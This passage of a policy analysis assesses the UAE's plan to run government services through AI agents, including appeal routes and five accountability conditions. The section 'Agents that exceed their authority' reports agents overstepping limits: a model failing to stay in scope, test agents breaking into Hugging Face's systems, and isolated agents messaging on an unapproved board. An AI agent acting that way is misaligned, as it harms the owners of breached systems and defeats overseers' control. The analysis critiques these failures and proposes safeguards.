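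The critics' evidence comes mainly from Australia, the Netherlands, Arkansas and Idaho, where the systems were much simpler than AI agents. Those cases show how badly an agency can treat people when it automates carelessly, but not how often an AI agent would make mistakes. They are more relevant to the plan's two-year deadline, which is short for carefully testing systems that would run half a government.

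### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents can also do harm by taking actions that nobody authorised. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unapproved board.

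These were very capable models, and the task in the second case was hacking. An agent that renews passports has a narrower job and perhaps a weaker model, so the incidents provide little evidence of how often it would overstep. But they show that a developer cannot rely on an instruction to keep an agent within its limits. Microsoft, one of FedAI's partners, sells access to OpenAI's models, although it is not clear from the list of partners which models the government's agents use.

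The control tower only partly addresses this problem, because recording a forbidden action does not undo it. A safer design would make the action impossible. For example, if a permit agent needs to know an applicant's salary, the agency can let it read the salary record without letting it change the record or open her medical file. This becomes harder as the government connects more services, since an assistant such as Mira is useful because it can reach many of them. The bank-style permissions that Al Olama described would help if the system enforced them rather than only telling the agent to respect them.

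### What a resident could do about a wrong decision

The project's official targets cover speed, accuracy, security and training, with none for appeals. Khaleej Times explains how Mira will handle documents, fees and the progress of an application, but not how a resident could contest a refusal. For now, residents would have to rely on existing remedies for decisions by officials.

Tax decisions have one of the clearer routes of appeal. Under the 2022 tax procedures law, a business can ask the tax authority to reconsider a decision, then object to a disputes committee and, if the sum is large enough, go to court. The business must normally pay the disputed tax before the committee will hear its objection, so a mistaken assessment can hurt a small company even if it eventually wins.

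In other cases a person can sue. Article 102 of the constitution gives federal courts jurisdiction over administrative disputes between the federation and individuals, and judges can annul an unlawful decision. They do not review "acts of sovereignty", which can include decisions on national security. Gabriela Knaul, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reported in 2015, after visiting the country, that the executive controlled the judiciary in practice, although the constitution declares judges independent. She was also concerned that many judges were foreigners on short contracts that the authorities could decline to renew. Her assessment is more than ten years old, and courts may well be freer in a dispute about a licence fee than in a political trial. Still, her findings give reason to doubt that a judge would halt a project the president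 had ordered.

The UAE's 2021 data protection law has a provision similar to the EU's Article 22. It lets people object to automated decisions that have legal consequences or seriously affect them. However, the law exempts government bodies that process personal data. A resident may therefore have a right to object when a private employer's software rejects her job application, but not when a ministry's software refuses her a permit.

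Foreigners, who make up almost nine-tenths of the population, are in the weakest position. They cannot vote for the Federal National Council, and their right to stay usually depends on a job, a family member or an investment. If an agent rejects a foreign nurse's residency renewal because her employer entered the wrong passport number, she may have to stop work while she looks for the mistake. If she sues, the proceedings will mostly be in Arabic, and her permission to stay may run out before a judge reads the file. The authorities can also deport a foreigner on grounds of public interest without a criminal conviction. Few people in her place would sue a ministry over such an error, although many would ask their employer to correct it.

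Al Olama says the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for the harm the agent causes. This is the right principle, and Albania's Constitutional Court adopted a similar one. But the principle helps the nurse only if someone in the institution has to answer her.

### How the plan fares on the five conditions

Since most of the agents have yet to start work, several of the answers are provisional.

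1. Notice: unknown. People who use Mira will know that they are dealing with AI. The government has not committed itself to telling them when an agent has also decided their application.
2. Reasons: unknown. The control tower should give auditors a record of how an agent reached its result, but the record is for oversight within the government. Al Olama did not say that residents or judges could see it.
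3. A named official with power to change the result: unmet so far. The plan names the ministers who must deliver it and makes institutions responsible for harm, but an applicant needs the name of someone who can reopen her file. Hetarth Patel of the software company WebEngage told Khaleej Times that residents would expect to be able to reach a human, which the government could still arrange before Mira opens.
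4. A court that is obeyed: met on paper and doubtful in practice. Courts can annul administrative decisions, but none has yet had to rule on an agent's decision under this plan, and their independence from the executive is in question.
5. The ability to work without the machine: met for now. The federal government still has its staff, and people can use the existing channels for services that Mira does not yet offer. This could change after 2027, when Mira is supposed to cover everything. The government is training its employees to use AI, which will not keep them in practice at deciding cases without it.
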